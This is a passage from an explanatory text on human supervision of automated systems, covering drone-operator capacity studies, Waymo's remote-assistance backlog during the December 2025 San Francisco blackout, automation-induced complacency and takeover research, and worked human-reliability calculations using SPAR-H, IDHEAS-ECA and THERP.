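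Only three people used each version, so the differences between them are tentative. The times would not apply to real drones, because the simulation ran several times faster than a real mission. The researchers also took inactivity as a sign that an operator had not noticed a problem, so someone thinking hard about a drone might have been counted as unaware of it. Still, the delay attributed to unnoticed problems was more than seven times as long as the delay from queueing, a difference that is hard to attribute to these limitations alone. Shortening the queue alone would have left most of the waiting in place.

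### How many machines people have managed

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, reviewed experiments and estimates from several research groups, which reached very different numbers:

| Machines per person | What the person supervised | What the automation did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Small drones, including their routes and cameras | Helped with both, and had to be reliable |
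| 5 | Combat drones attacking air defences | Gave varying amounts of help with decisions |
| 8 | Munitions that search for targets | Found targets and shared out the work, using abilities not yet in service |
| 12 | Tomahawk cruise missiles | All the flying and navigation |

The figure of 12 comes from an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, in which people dealt only with the missiles' overall mission. The numbers rise down the table mainly because the person had less to do for each machine. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues doubted that the studies could be meaningfully compared, since they differed in their level of automation and their definition of control.

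A person may also keep up with more machines by checking each one less. In one of the reviewed projects, operators supervised four, six or eight combat drones that proposed their own targets and routes. The proposals were usually right, and operators got into the habit of accepting them. With more automation, they approved more attacks on things that were not targets. The designers settled on four drones per person. A capacity figure based only on whether operators kept up would not reflect these wrong approvals, so it is weak evidence of how reliably they intervene.

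### How firm is the 70 per cent guideline?

A common rule in this field is that a supervisor should be busy no more than about 70 per cent of the time. Cummings and Mitchell wrote that several studies, including the missile experiment, had found significantly worse performance above that level. Neerincx's customary limit for naval crews is similar, at 70 to 80 per cent.

In a later experiment with 74 participants, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings found that operators with higher utilization took longer to turn to the vehicles that needed them. This suggests that the extended fan-out formula overestimates how many machines one person can supervise if an analyst uses a fixed value for this attention delay, because adding machines would lengthen the delay as well as the queue.

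These results support the idea that delays get worse as people get busier. They give weaker support for setting the limit at 70 per cent, because the average wait in the queue rises smoothly through that point, from 45 seconds at 60 per cent utilization to 70 seconds at 70 per cent and 120 seconds at 80 per cent. How high utilization can go depends on the deadline. In the random-arrival queue with 30-second tasks, it can reach only about 45 per cent if 95 per cent of requests must get attention within two minutes, but about 85 per cent if the deadline is ten minutes.

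Utilization also does not measure how demanding the busy time is, which is why Neerincx could expect an operator on the Dutch frigate to fail while staying within the customary limit. In the drone experiment, the longest delays built up while operators were doing nothing, so their utilization would have looked comfortably low. Averaging can also hide a fully busy hour, since someone who is 40 per cent busy for one hour and fully busy for the next averages 70 per cent.

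The guideline is a reasonable warning level for work that resembles the experiments. For other work, how long a machine can safely wait is a better starting point for setting the limit. A very low figure is not necessarily safe, because long quiet periods also cause problems.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car would send a request to a remote assistance agent to confirm that it was safe to go. The car would then wait for the answer, which usually came promptly.

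Waymo (2026) gave the state regulator a timeline of the day:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first signals went dark. For several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. |
| About 3 pm | Waymo began to call cars back because its own facilities were losing power. |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rose well above the usual number, and answers took longer. Some cars stood waiting at junctions. |
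| About 5.55 pm | Waymo suspended its service and sped up the recall. |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo says that not all of these stops were at dark signals, and that some were due to ordinary traffic or other drivers. In more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car ended up driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. The county transport authority (SFCTA) published a summary of a March 2026 hearing that lists at least 63 retrievals, which is consistent with that percentage. The summary also gives a figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this seems to be the number of stops, not cars.

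Most crossings went well. Waymo's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop. But the rest caused serious trouble. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

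Emergency services had a hotline to Waymo for this kind of problem, but the surge in requests delayed answers there too. As in the Washington control tower, one event overloaded both the normal channel and its backup.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The timeline partly supports him, since signals had been dark for about five hours before requests surged, and nearly another hour passed before Waymo suspended the service. But the software decided when a car would send a request and wait, so the operational and software failures are hard to separate. Waymo called the situation a novel challenge. "This is not an edge case," said Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone studies, in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025),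 pointing out that California loses power all the time.

### Requests with a common cause

The queueing formulas assume that machines need help independently of one another. This is roughly true when one car meets a badly parked van and another, across town, meets a road closure, but it is false in a blackout, when many cars can need help at once.

Suppose 800 cars share ten agents, and each car sends one 30-second request an hour at a random moment. The agents can handle 1,200 requests an hour and receive 800, so their utilization is 67 per cent. In ten minutes they can expect about 133 requests and have time for 200. The actual number will usually fall between about 110 and 156, because random variations among so many independent cars largely cancel out. A large shared pool of agents is therefore much safer than a single supervisor at the same utilization. A manager looking at months of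 such data could reasonably conclude that ten agents are plenty.

Now the power fails, and 400 of the cars reach dark signals within a few minutes. Ten agents clear 20 requests a minute, so the last car waits about 20 minutes, even if no ordinary requests arrive. Twice as many agents would still need ten minutes. No company is likely to pay for the 200 agents needed to clear the backlog in one minute, because they would be busy only about 3 per cent of the time on a normal day.

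A fixed fleet limits the backlog because a stuck car sends no second request, but cars waiting on a road can create more work by blocking others. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed this happening to some robotaxis in pictures of the blackout. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests that agents may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case. Smith also speculated that poor sorting and assignment of requests could make delays spiral beyond what the shortage of agents alone would cause. Waymo has confirmed the backlog, but not that poor sorting and assignment made it worse.

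Smith's point about order applies to other fleets. An ambulance, or a car that is holding up five others, should go to the front of the queue, even though answering requests in the order they arrive seems fair. A person or program then has to identify these vehicles, which in a jam means considering many cars together.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for surges in requests about dead traffic signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Both make more sense than hiring enough agents for the worst day. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they worked in smaller outages. A check that takes an agent a few seconds per car can be harmless for a small fleet but unworkable when every car in a large fleet needs it at once. Marking an area as blacked out only helps with a cause Waymo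 has foreseen, however, and the next surge may come from something other than a power cut.

In Wuhan, China, more than 100 robotaxis run by Baidu stopped at about the same time one evening in spring 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that police blamed a "system malfunction". A screen in one car displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Some passengers were afraid to get out because they were in the middle lane of a ring road. The fault seems to have been in the robotaxi system rather than the city around it, but again too many cars needed help from staff at once.

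### How many agents are on duty

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, a far higher ratio than in any of the drone studies.

The two kinds of number are not really comparable, because a Waymo agent answers requests rather than watching particular cars. When a car detects that it needs advice, it sends a request, which the system passes to a free agent with the right training. This removes most of the noticing delays that dominated the drone experiment, at least for problems the car can recognise. The figure of 43 is also rough, because some of the 70 agents deal with collisions and the police, and not every car is on the road at once.

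Another way to judge the staffing is by rides. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides a week, or 34 for each hour of an agent's time. If every ride produced one 30-second request, the agents would be busy about 28 per cent of the time. The true number of requests is unknown. All seven companies that US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to say how often their remote staff step in, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Even a low average workload would not show how the agents would cope with a blackout.

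The letters that Aurora (2026) and the six other companies sent to Markey give some idea of how they plan staffing. Waymo bases its staffing on records of requests by city and time of day, and on forecasts of trips and mileage. This should work well for a Friday evening rush. Waymo also says it can bring in more agents when needed. It says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers, but some cars could not do so at the dark signals.

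Zoox, another robotaxi company, said in its letter that it monitors its remote staff's utilization in real time. If necessary, it adds staff, moves work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Of the policies in the letters, this comes closest to treating the supervisor as a server with limited capacity. Cutting the number of cars reduces future requests, but it would not immediately help cars already stuck at junctions. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, said that a truck should pull over safely if nobody answers, so that a late reply delays the truck without making it unsafe.

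Markey's report emphasizes the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent, which is about a quarter of a second for Waymo's staff in the Philippines. The shortest stop that Waymo counted in the blackout lasted about two minutes, or 480 times as long. Accuracy matters as well as speed, and the report also cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that passed a school bus displaying its stop sign after an agent had given the car incorrect information.

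At the hearing in March, Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors its ratio of remote operators to cars, or when it would increase its capacity to respond. In May, state officials asked the company how it protects riders during major disruptions, and in August they approved its expansion into more of California. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout, but California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) said that safe operation on the road was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles. The approval covered Waymo's passenger safety plan, so it does not show that anyone had tested whether there were enough remote operators for another surge.

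In *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Stumpf relays an October 2026 report that Waymo had about 4,000 cars and planned to have 20,000 within 14 months. At February's ratio of cars to agents, that fleet would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer, because its cars send fewer requests per mile as the software improves. Fewer requests would lower the agents' average utilization, but if more of the cars are in any one city, a power cut there could stop more of them at once.

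## Taking over after a long quiet period

Better automation can make the average shift quieter for pilots, plant operators and Waymo's remote agents, but it does not make emergencies easier. When the automation fails, the supervisor has to take over its work, deal with whatever went wrong and find out what has been happening, at the same time.

Suppose that controlling a plant by hand takes half of an operator's capacity, and a disturbance takes another 30 per cent while it lasts. An operator who only supervises uses 15 per cent. When the disturbance comes, this operator takes on the same 80 per cent, and needs another 40 per cent to catch up on the state of the plant and correct mistakes made through lack of practice. With one 20-minute disturbance in an eight-hour shift, the loads would be:

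| | Controlling by hand | Supervising, then taking over |
|---|---|---|
| Load in ordinary operation | 50% | 15% |
| Load during the disturbance | 80% | 120% |
| Average over the shift | 51% | 19% |

These percentages are invented, but they show how automation can cut the average load by more than half and still raise the peak above what one person can manage. Researchers use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for the drop in performance that follows, because the person was outside the control loop when the trouble started.

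### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants, gives the best-known explanation of the problem. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can. Operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, including taking over when conditions are abnormal. Bainbridge argued that an operator taking over needs to be more skilled and less heavily loaded than average, but that automation tends to produce the opposite.

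Operators' manual control skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. After years of monitoring, a veteran may control the plant like a beginner. The extra corrections add to the workload and make diagnosis harder, because the operator cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy adjustment.

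Knowledge of the plant fades too, since people recall most easily what they use often. In cognitive load theory, an operator who has lost the schema for a leaking tank must again combine the separate readings. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of 1983 relied on supervisors who had learned their skills through manual control, and that later generations would not have this experience.

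An operator whose skills are fresh can still lose awareness of the process. People who control a process by hand keep a mental picture of it, made up mostly of conclusions and predictions rather than raw readings. This picture takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In the example of the leaking tank, an operator who spent 15 of the 20 available minutes doing this would have five left to find and stop the leak.

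An up-to-date picture of the system does not help with every failure. Bainbridge thought that an operator who had been in control all along would be no better prepared for a fault that develops within seconds and without warning. Awareness matters most when a fault leaves some time to think, but not enough to work out the system's state from scratch.

The third problem is monitoring itself, which requires vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention when very little happens. Bainbridge, citing Norman Mackworth's experiments from around 1950, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention of this kind for more than about half an hour. Alarms therefore have to do the basic monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators keep a log doesn't reliably solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing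 what they are.

Even a supervisor who never got bored would face some of the difficulty. A computer can make decisions faster than a person and take more factors into account, so the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Trying to check more closely adds work. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer's.

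Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If an automatic valve had kept topping up the leaking tank, the level would have stayed at 75 per cent until the leak became too large for the valve to offset. The operator would then have faced a bigger leak without having seen the level falling earlier.

*Ironies of Automation* is an argument based on other people's studies, not an experiment. It describes three problems that develop at different speeds. Attention can lapse within half an hour and awareness within a shift, but skills may take months or years to fade. Laboratory experiments usually last a few hours, so they can test the effects on attention and awareness much more easily than the loss of skill.

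### Missing failures while doing something else

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that people miss more failures when they get used to an automated monitor. In four half-hour sessions on a flight simulator, forty people did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

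For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed. But when monitoring was their only task, participants caught these very efficiently with either kind of routine.

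Researchers call this complacency: checking the automation too little because you assume it is working. The single-task result suggests that competition for attention was a large part of the cause. People with three tasks seem to have concentrated on the two that needed their constant input. Automation whose reliability kept changing gave them more reason to keep checking it.

That result is also hard to reconcile with the strongest form of Bainbridge's claim about vigilance. If monitoring for rare faults were impossible, people who did nothing else should have performed badly. However, the sessions lasted only half an hour, about as long as Bainbridge thought people could stay attentive. An experiment also has to include enough malfunctions to measure how often people detect them, whereas a real supervisor may wait months for one. The experiment therefore does not show that a person with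 no other duties would still be alert at the end of a night shift.

Giving supervisors other work to fill the quiet hours may keep them awake, but it can also compete with the monitoring. Experience does not reliably prevent complacency. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

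### Hours with very little to do

A person can also have so little to do that their attention drifts, which is called underload. In 2009, the pilots of a Northwest Airlines flight lost track of where they were and flew about 150 miles past their destination. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cites this case as one reason for studying the problem.

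Hart's participants supervised a simulated network of unmanned vehicles on a long mission to search for targets, track them and destroy hostile ones. To make the job boring, Hart had an automated planner do much of the work. The amount of work required varied between participants but was always low.

Whatever the mission required, the participants found themselves things to do and tended towards a similar level of utilization, well above what was necessary. They still spent most of their time distracted, and they paid less attention to the mission as the hours went by. Yet their performance did not necessarily suffer. They did better in some respects and worse in others than people in an earlier experiment with a moderate workload.

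People who gave the mission more of their attention performed better, especially at tracking targets. Some of the top performers managed the boredom by concentrating extremely hard, while others switched their attention in and out of the mission to stay engaged.

Busier people did better at searching for targets and destroying them, but they made it harder for the automation to track targets. A supervisor who intervenes mainly to have something to do may therefore interfere with automation that is working properly. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present. They may have done this to relieve boredom, although it would also have kept up their skills.

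Hart's results are good evidence against a simple rule that low workload causes poor performance. They are less informative about takeovers, because the scores measured routine mission work and not recovery from an unexpected automation failure. A distracted person can do routine work well if new tasks are easy to notice and can wait a few minutes, but may do badly when a fault is hard to see and must be handled quickly.

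### Taking back the wheel

Researchers have run far more takeover experiments on driving than on process control. A conditionally automated car drives itself until it reaches a situation it cannot handle, then prompts the driver to take over. The time budget is how long the driver has to do so, and the take-over time is how long the driver actually needs to regain control.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Average take-over times were shorter when:

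- the situation was more urgent;
- the driver was not holding a device such as a phone;
- the driver was not doing another task that required looking at something;
- the driver had already been through a takeover in the same experiment;
- the request came as a sound or vibration, rather than only as a visual signal or not at all.

Age had no consistent effect. Drivers took over faster if they had done it before, so the average time in an experiment that repeats the event several times will be shorter than the time drivers would need the first time. On a real road, a driver's first takeover may come after months without one.

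Zhang and colleagues also found that take-over times varied more in conditions where the average was longer. The variation matters because safety depends on the slowest drivers. Suppose drivers have 8 seconds to take over, their times follow a lognormal distribution (one with a long right-hand tail), and the standard deviation is always half the average. If the average is 3 seconds, about 1 per cent of drivers will be late. If using a phone doubles the average to 6 seconds, about 20 per cent will be late. If the standard deviation had stayed at 1.5 seconds, only about 10 per cent would be.

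Alerts seem to shorten take-over times considerably. In a pooled analysis of 51 studies, take-over alerts were associated with times about 65 per cent shorter, and head-up displays, which project information into the driver's line of sight, with times about 15 per cent shorter. Responses were also about 11 per cent faster for each increment in traffic volume, perhaps because drivers feel more urgency or watch the road more closely when it is busy. But heavier traffic also leaves less room for mistakes, so faster responses are not necessarily safer.

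Drivers with a larger time budget generally take longer to respond but handle the takeover better. A short takeover time may therefore mean that the driver was alert, or that the driver had no time to look around and took the wheel without knowing what was in the next lane.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, reports that giving drivers too little time to take over compromises safety and comfort, but giving them too much can make them less alert.

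What else the driver is doing affects the takeover, and "distraction" is too broad a term for it. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, classifies other tasks by their demands on vision, hearing, movement and thought. Listening to a podcast mainly involves hearing and thought, while writing a text also occupies the eyes and at least one hand. The 2019 results give the clearest reason to worry about tasks that occupy the eyes and hands, and they fit multiple resource theory, since driving needs both.

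Simple experiments can make takeovers look easier than they are. In a pooled analysis of 36 papers, takeover times and crash rates were lower in less complex experiments that used basic simulators and gave drivers no second task. These features tended to occur together, so their separate effects are hard to estimate.

Researchers agree less about drivers' workload before the takeover. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, describe the earlier literature as mixed, with only some studies finding that partial automation leaves drivers with an unsuitable workload. A driver who has to watch the automation closely may be working quite hard, while one who trusts it may be doing almost nothing. Their average workload would be a poor measure of how ready either was to take over.

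### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

If being out of the loop causes the problem, more automation should make it worse. Automation can increase by taking on later stages of a job. In the tank example, a computer might highlight the falling level, diagnose a leak, recommend closing a valve, or close the valve itself. Automation can also increase by having more authority at any stage, for instance by acting unless the operator objects. Researchers call the combination of the two the degree of automation.

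Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend a prediction called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. A higher degree of automation should improve performance and reduce workload while everything works, but make performance worse when the automation fails. Their evidence comes mainly from their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which gave these average rank correlations:

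| Outcome | Correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Routine performance | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | −0.34 |
| Reported workload | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

A correlation of +1 would mean the outcome rose with every step up in automation. The pattern fits the prediction, but only nine of the experiments measured performance after a failure. The analysis also counted only statistically significant differences between conditions, so a study too small to detect an effect could count as evidence that there was none. One of the 18 was Cummings and Mitchell's small drone experiment.

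The effect was strongest where automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. In the experiments that compared systems that select actions with systems that don't, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. Performance could plausibly start to suffer at this point because a person who still has to choose what to do must keep up with the situation. But only two of these experiments seem to have measured performance after a failure, so the correlation is much less reliable than its size suggests.

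Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction with licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed procedures on a computerized system, at levels ranging from manual operation to a high degree of automation. In each scenario, a relief valve failed to close.

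The results contradicted the prediction. Situation awareness improved as the degree of automation rose, and there was no detectable effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with the failure. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), the same researchers reported two other studies that failed to find the expected harm:

- In a 2002 experiment at a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance after a failure, situation awareness or workload. The participants were mostly engineers working alone, and they did not have to use the procedure system.
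- In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. An initial screening identified 17 of 144 cases in which operators were probably out of the loop, but after experts had analysed them, the researchers concluded that the expected losses of performance were absent.

Jamieson and Skraaning also compared their results with four earlier studies in realistic settings. In those that measured recovery from a failure, more automation did not make recovery significantly worse. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they questioned whether existing data were suitable for design decisions about complex work.

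### What could reconcile the results

Wickens and colleagues welcomed the use of real operators but did not accept the experiment as a proper test of the lumberjack effect. Their main objection was that the effect concerns failures of the automation, such as a procedure system that recommends a wrong step, whereas in the nuclear experiment a valve in the plant failed while the procedure system worked correctly. As long as a system that helps people manage faults keeps working, it might well help more when it does more.

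Both sets of results could then be right. More automation might help a crew with a broken valve and harm the same crew when the automation is wrong about the valve. But the distinction is less clear in practice, because the stuck valve stopped the automated procedure and the crews had to take over from it. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that definitions of automation failure have been either too narrow or too broad, and uses three aviation events to challenge the narrow ones. It may not matter much to an operator who has to act whether the automation stopped because of its own software or because of something in the plant.

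The measure of situation awareness is a more serious problem. After each scenario, the operators rated how important the readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators at Three Mile Island would probably have rated the relief valve's position as very important, but they were wrong about whether the valve was open. The improvement in the nuclear experiment may therefore reflect a better understanding of which readings mattered rather than better knowledge of the plant's state.

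The lack of an effect on performance is also weak evidence on its own, because only eight crews took part. Jamieson and Skraaning later added data from two more scenarios and still found no effect on response time or task performance. This makes a large effect less likely, at least for this kind of failure.

The operators' own opinions were closer to the lumberjack prediction, because they reported more difficulty with out-of-the-loop performance when the degree of automation was higher. Wickens and colleagues thought this deserved more weight. Experienced operators may have noticed a loss of margin that did not yet affect their performance.

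Surprise may also account for some of the difference. Every scenario included a stuck relief valve, so after the first one the crews had reason to look for another. Some crews still failed to find the solution or took a long time to apply it, so repetition had not made the problem trivial.

The kind of additional work could matter too. In the 1993 flight simulator, tracking and fuel management drew people's attention away from the system they were supposed to monitor. The nuclear crews also had to handle several problems at once, but these all concerned the same plant. Working on one part of a plant may help a crew keep track of the rest, and crew members can tell each other what they have noticed. This could make automation less harmful in a control room than in a laboratory, although none of these experiments tested this directly.

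A better test would give licensed crews an automated procedure that unexpectedly skips a step or recommends a wrong one. The researchers would ask the crews about the plant's actual state during the scenario and compare several degrees of automation before and after the error. With enough crews, this could show whether the lumberjack effect occurs among experts when the automation itself is at fault.

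A study of licensed crews using an automated procedure for a few hours would not test Bainbridge's point about lost practice, because the crews have been trained to run a plant and will not forget how in that time. To find out what automation does to those skills, researchers would have to follow operators for years as they did less and less of the work by hand.

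## Estimating the probability that an intervention fails

Engineers who assess the safety of a nuclear plant need to know how often its operators would fail in an emergency. They can seldom find out by counting failures, because serious accidents are rare and simulator sessions with licensed crews are expensive. To be 95 per cent confident that crews fail at a task less than once in 100 attempts, an engineer would need about 300 attempts with no failures.

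Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that a person or crew will fail at a defined task under stated conditions. Engineers put this human error probability into a larger model of how equipment failures and human failures could combine to cause an accident.

In most methods, the analyst defines the task, takes a base error probability for tasks of that type and adjusts it for conditions such as stress, training and display quality. The definition has to include what counts as success. For example, if a crew must cool a reactor below a certain temperature, the task ends when the reactor reaches that temperature, not when the crew starts cooling it.

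### An example in SPAR-H

SPAR-H is one of the simpler methods. The Idaho National Laboratory developed it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and published it in 2005. SPAR-H's base probability of failure is 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. The analyst rates eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, displays and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, which is 1 for a normal condition and higher for a bad one.

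Suppose an operator has to diagnose a fault under high stress (×2), the problem is highly complex (×5) and the displays are poor (×10). If everything else is normal, the calculation is:

0.01 × 2 × 5 × 10 = 1.0

Taken literally, this means the operator is certain to fail. SPAR-H therefore has a correction for cases in which three or more conditions are worse than normal:

probability = (base × product of multipliers) ÷ (base × (product of multipliers − 1) + 1)

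The product of the multipliers is 100, so the corrected probability is 1 ÷ 1.99, or about 0.50. The correction multiplies the odds instead of the probability. A probability of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying by 100 makes them 100 to 99, which is just over even.

With normal displays, only stress and complexity would be bad, and the estimate would fall to 0.01 × 2 × 5, or 0.10. This sort of comparison is probably the best use of such a simple method, because it gives an engineer a reason to improve the displays before spending money on something else.

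The correction can also make high stress appear to have no effect, or even to reduce the probability of failure. If the stress in the example were normal, only two conditions would be bad, so the correction would not apply and the estimate would be 0.01 × 5 × 10 = 0.50, the same as with high stress. If the displays were misleading rather than poor, their multiplier would be 50. The estimate with normal stress would then be 2.5, which the analyst would have to treat as certain failure, but high stress would bring in the correction and reduce the estimate to 0.83. This implausible reduction comes entirely from the rule about when to apply the correction.

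### How IDHEAS-ECA puts numbers on load

In IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC's newer method, the base probability of failing at each of the four steps in an intervention depends on how familiar the situation is, how good the information is and how complex the task is. Seventeen other conditions can then raise it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's tables include several kinds of load that cognitive load theory would recognise:

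| Step and type of load | Base probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Noticing, with several signals competing for attention | fewer than 7 signals: 0.003; 7 to 11: 0.01; 11 to 20: 0.1; more than 20: 0.3 |
| Understanding, with several messages to interpret | fewer than 11 messages: 0.01; 11 to 15: 0.05; 15 to 20: 0.1; more than 20: 0.3 |
| Understanding, with several relations to combine | 2 relations: 0.02; 3: 0.045; 4: 0.1; more than 4: 0.3 |

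The variable in the last row is close to element interactivity. Going from three relations to five makes a failure to understand nearly seven times as likely. All three rows have a maximum of 0.3, so the base value is the same for an operator facing 25 signals as for one facing 110.

Consider again the operator who has to decide whether a tank is leaking, and who must relate three things: the falling level, the balance of the flows and the agreement of the gauges. The base probability of misunderstanding is 0.045. The method has a weight of 2 for related information that is spread out, 2 for time pressure and 1.2 for a sudden rise in workload after a long quiet period. It adds up the amounts by which the weights exceed 1:

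0.045 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2) = 0.144

Multiplying the weights, as SPAR-H does, would have given 0.216. With all the readings in one place, the estimate falls from 0.144 to 0.099.

Now suppose the operator also has a demanding second task, with a weight of 30, during the diagnosis. The result rises to 1.45, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Adding the weights makes such results less likely than multiplying them would, but the formula has no equivalent of SPAR-H's correction, so the analyst can only treat failure as certain.

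### Running out of time

SPAR-H treats available time as one of its eight conditions. It multiplies the error probability for a diagnosis by 10 when there is barely enough time, and sets it to 1 when there is too little. IDHEAS-ECA estimates the probability of running out of time separately from the probability of an error in the four steps, and an intervention succeeds only if neither happens.

The chance that a crew responds too late depends on the slowest responses, as it does for drivers taking over a car, so the analyst needs a distribution of response times, not just an average. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommends a lognormal distribution because a few crews take much longer than the rest.

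Suppose a supervisor has 60 seconds to turn a drone away from a threat, and that response times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 40 seconds. Suppose also that the logarithm of the times has a standard deviation of 0.5, so about one response in six takes more than 1.65 times the median. On the logarithmic scale, the deadline is ln(60 ÷ 40) ÷ 0.5 = 0.81 standard deviations above the median, and about 21 per cent of responses come too late. If a heavier workload raises the median to 55 seconds, the deadline is only 0.17 standard deviations above it, and about 43 per cent are late.

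| Median response time | Late, if the spread is 0.5 | Late, if the spread is 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 21% | 7% |
| 55 seconds | 43% | 38% |

Both cases would pass if the only check were that the typical supervisor responds within a minute. If the supervisor also has a 10 per cent chance of making an error, the wider spread raises the overall probability of failure from 29 to 49 per cent. The true increase would probably be larger, because the same workload would also make errors more likely.

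The NRC suggests using the 0.28 spread when an analyst has only one estimate of the time required. It comes from actions by nuclear crews inside the control room, and the NRC warns that it may be too optimistic for work elsewhere. Trained crews following written procedures are probably more consistent than individual supervisors, so a wider spread seems more sensible for drones or robotaxis.

The deadline may be uncertain as well. In one of the NRC's examples, half of crews finish within 20 minutes and 95 per cent within 24. The time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. The chance of running late depends heavily on how the analyst represents the available time:

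| Assumption about the time available | Chance of running late |
|---|---|
| Always exactly 30 minutes | about 1 in 7,700 |
| Varies, with a lognormal distribution | about 1 in 340 |
| Varies, with a Weibull distribution | 1 in 40 |

The lognormal and Weibull distributions have the same median and 95th percentile. They differ mainly in how often the deadline is unusually short, and an analyst may have no data on that. The NRC therefore asks analysts to try several distributions, which seems essential when two plausible choices give results that differ by more than a factor of eight.

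### Why a second checker may add little

One response to an unreliable supervisor is to add another. If each misses one fault in ten and their misses are independent, together they will miss only one in a hundred.

But two people who watch the same console share its busy periods. Suppose the console is calm 90 per cent of the time, when each person misses 5 per cent of faults, and busy 10 per cent of the time, when each misses 55 per cent. If faults are equally likely at any moment, each person still misses 10 per cent overall. The chance that both miss a fault is:

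0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 0.0325

The probability that both people miss a fault is more than three times what it would be if their failures were independent, even though neither person influences the other. In busy periods, when help matters most, the pair still misses 30 per cent of faults. A misleading display can make the problem worse. A second operator at Three Mile Island who relied on the same lamp would probably also have concluded that the valve was closed.

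Many analysts allow for this with formulas from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, a method from the early 1980s. They judge how strongly the two failures depend on each other and choose one of five levels. In the table, N is the chance that the second person would miss the fault if the two were independent:

| Dependence | Chance that the second person misses what the first missed | Result if N is 0.1 | Chance that both miss |
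|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 0.10 | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.23 | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 10% |

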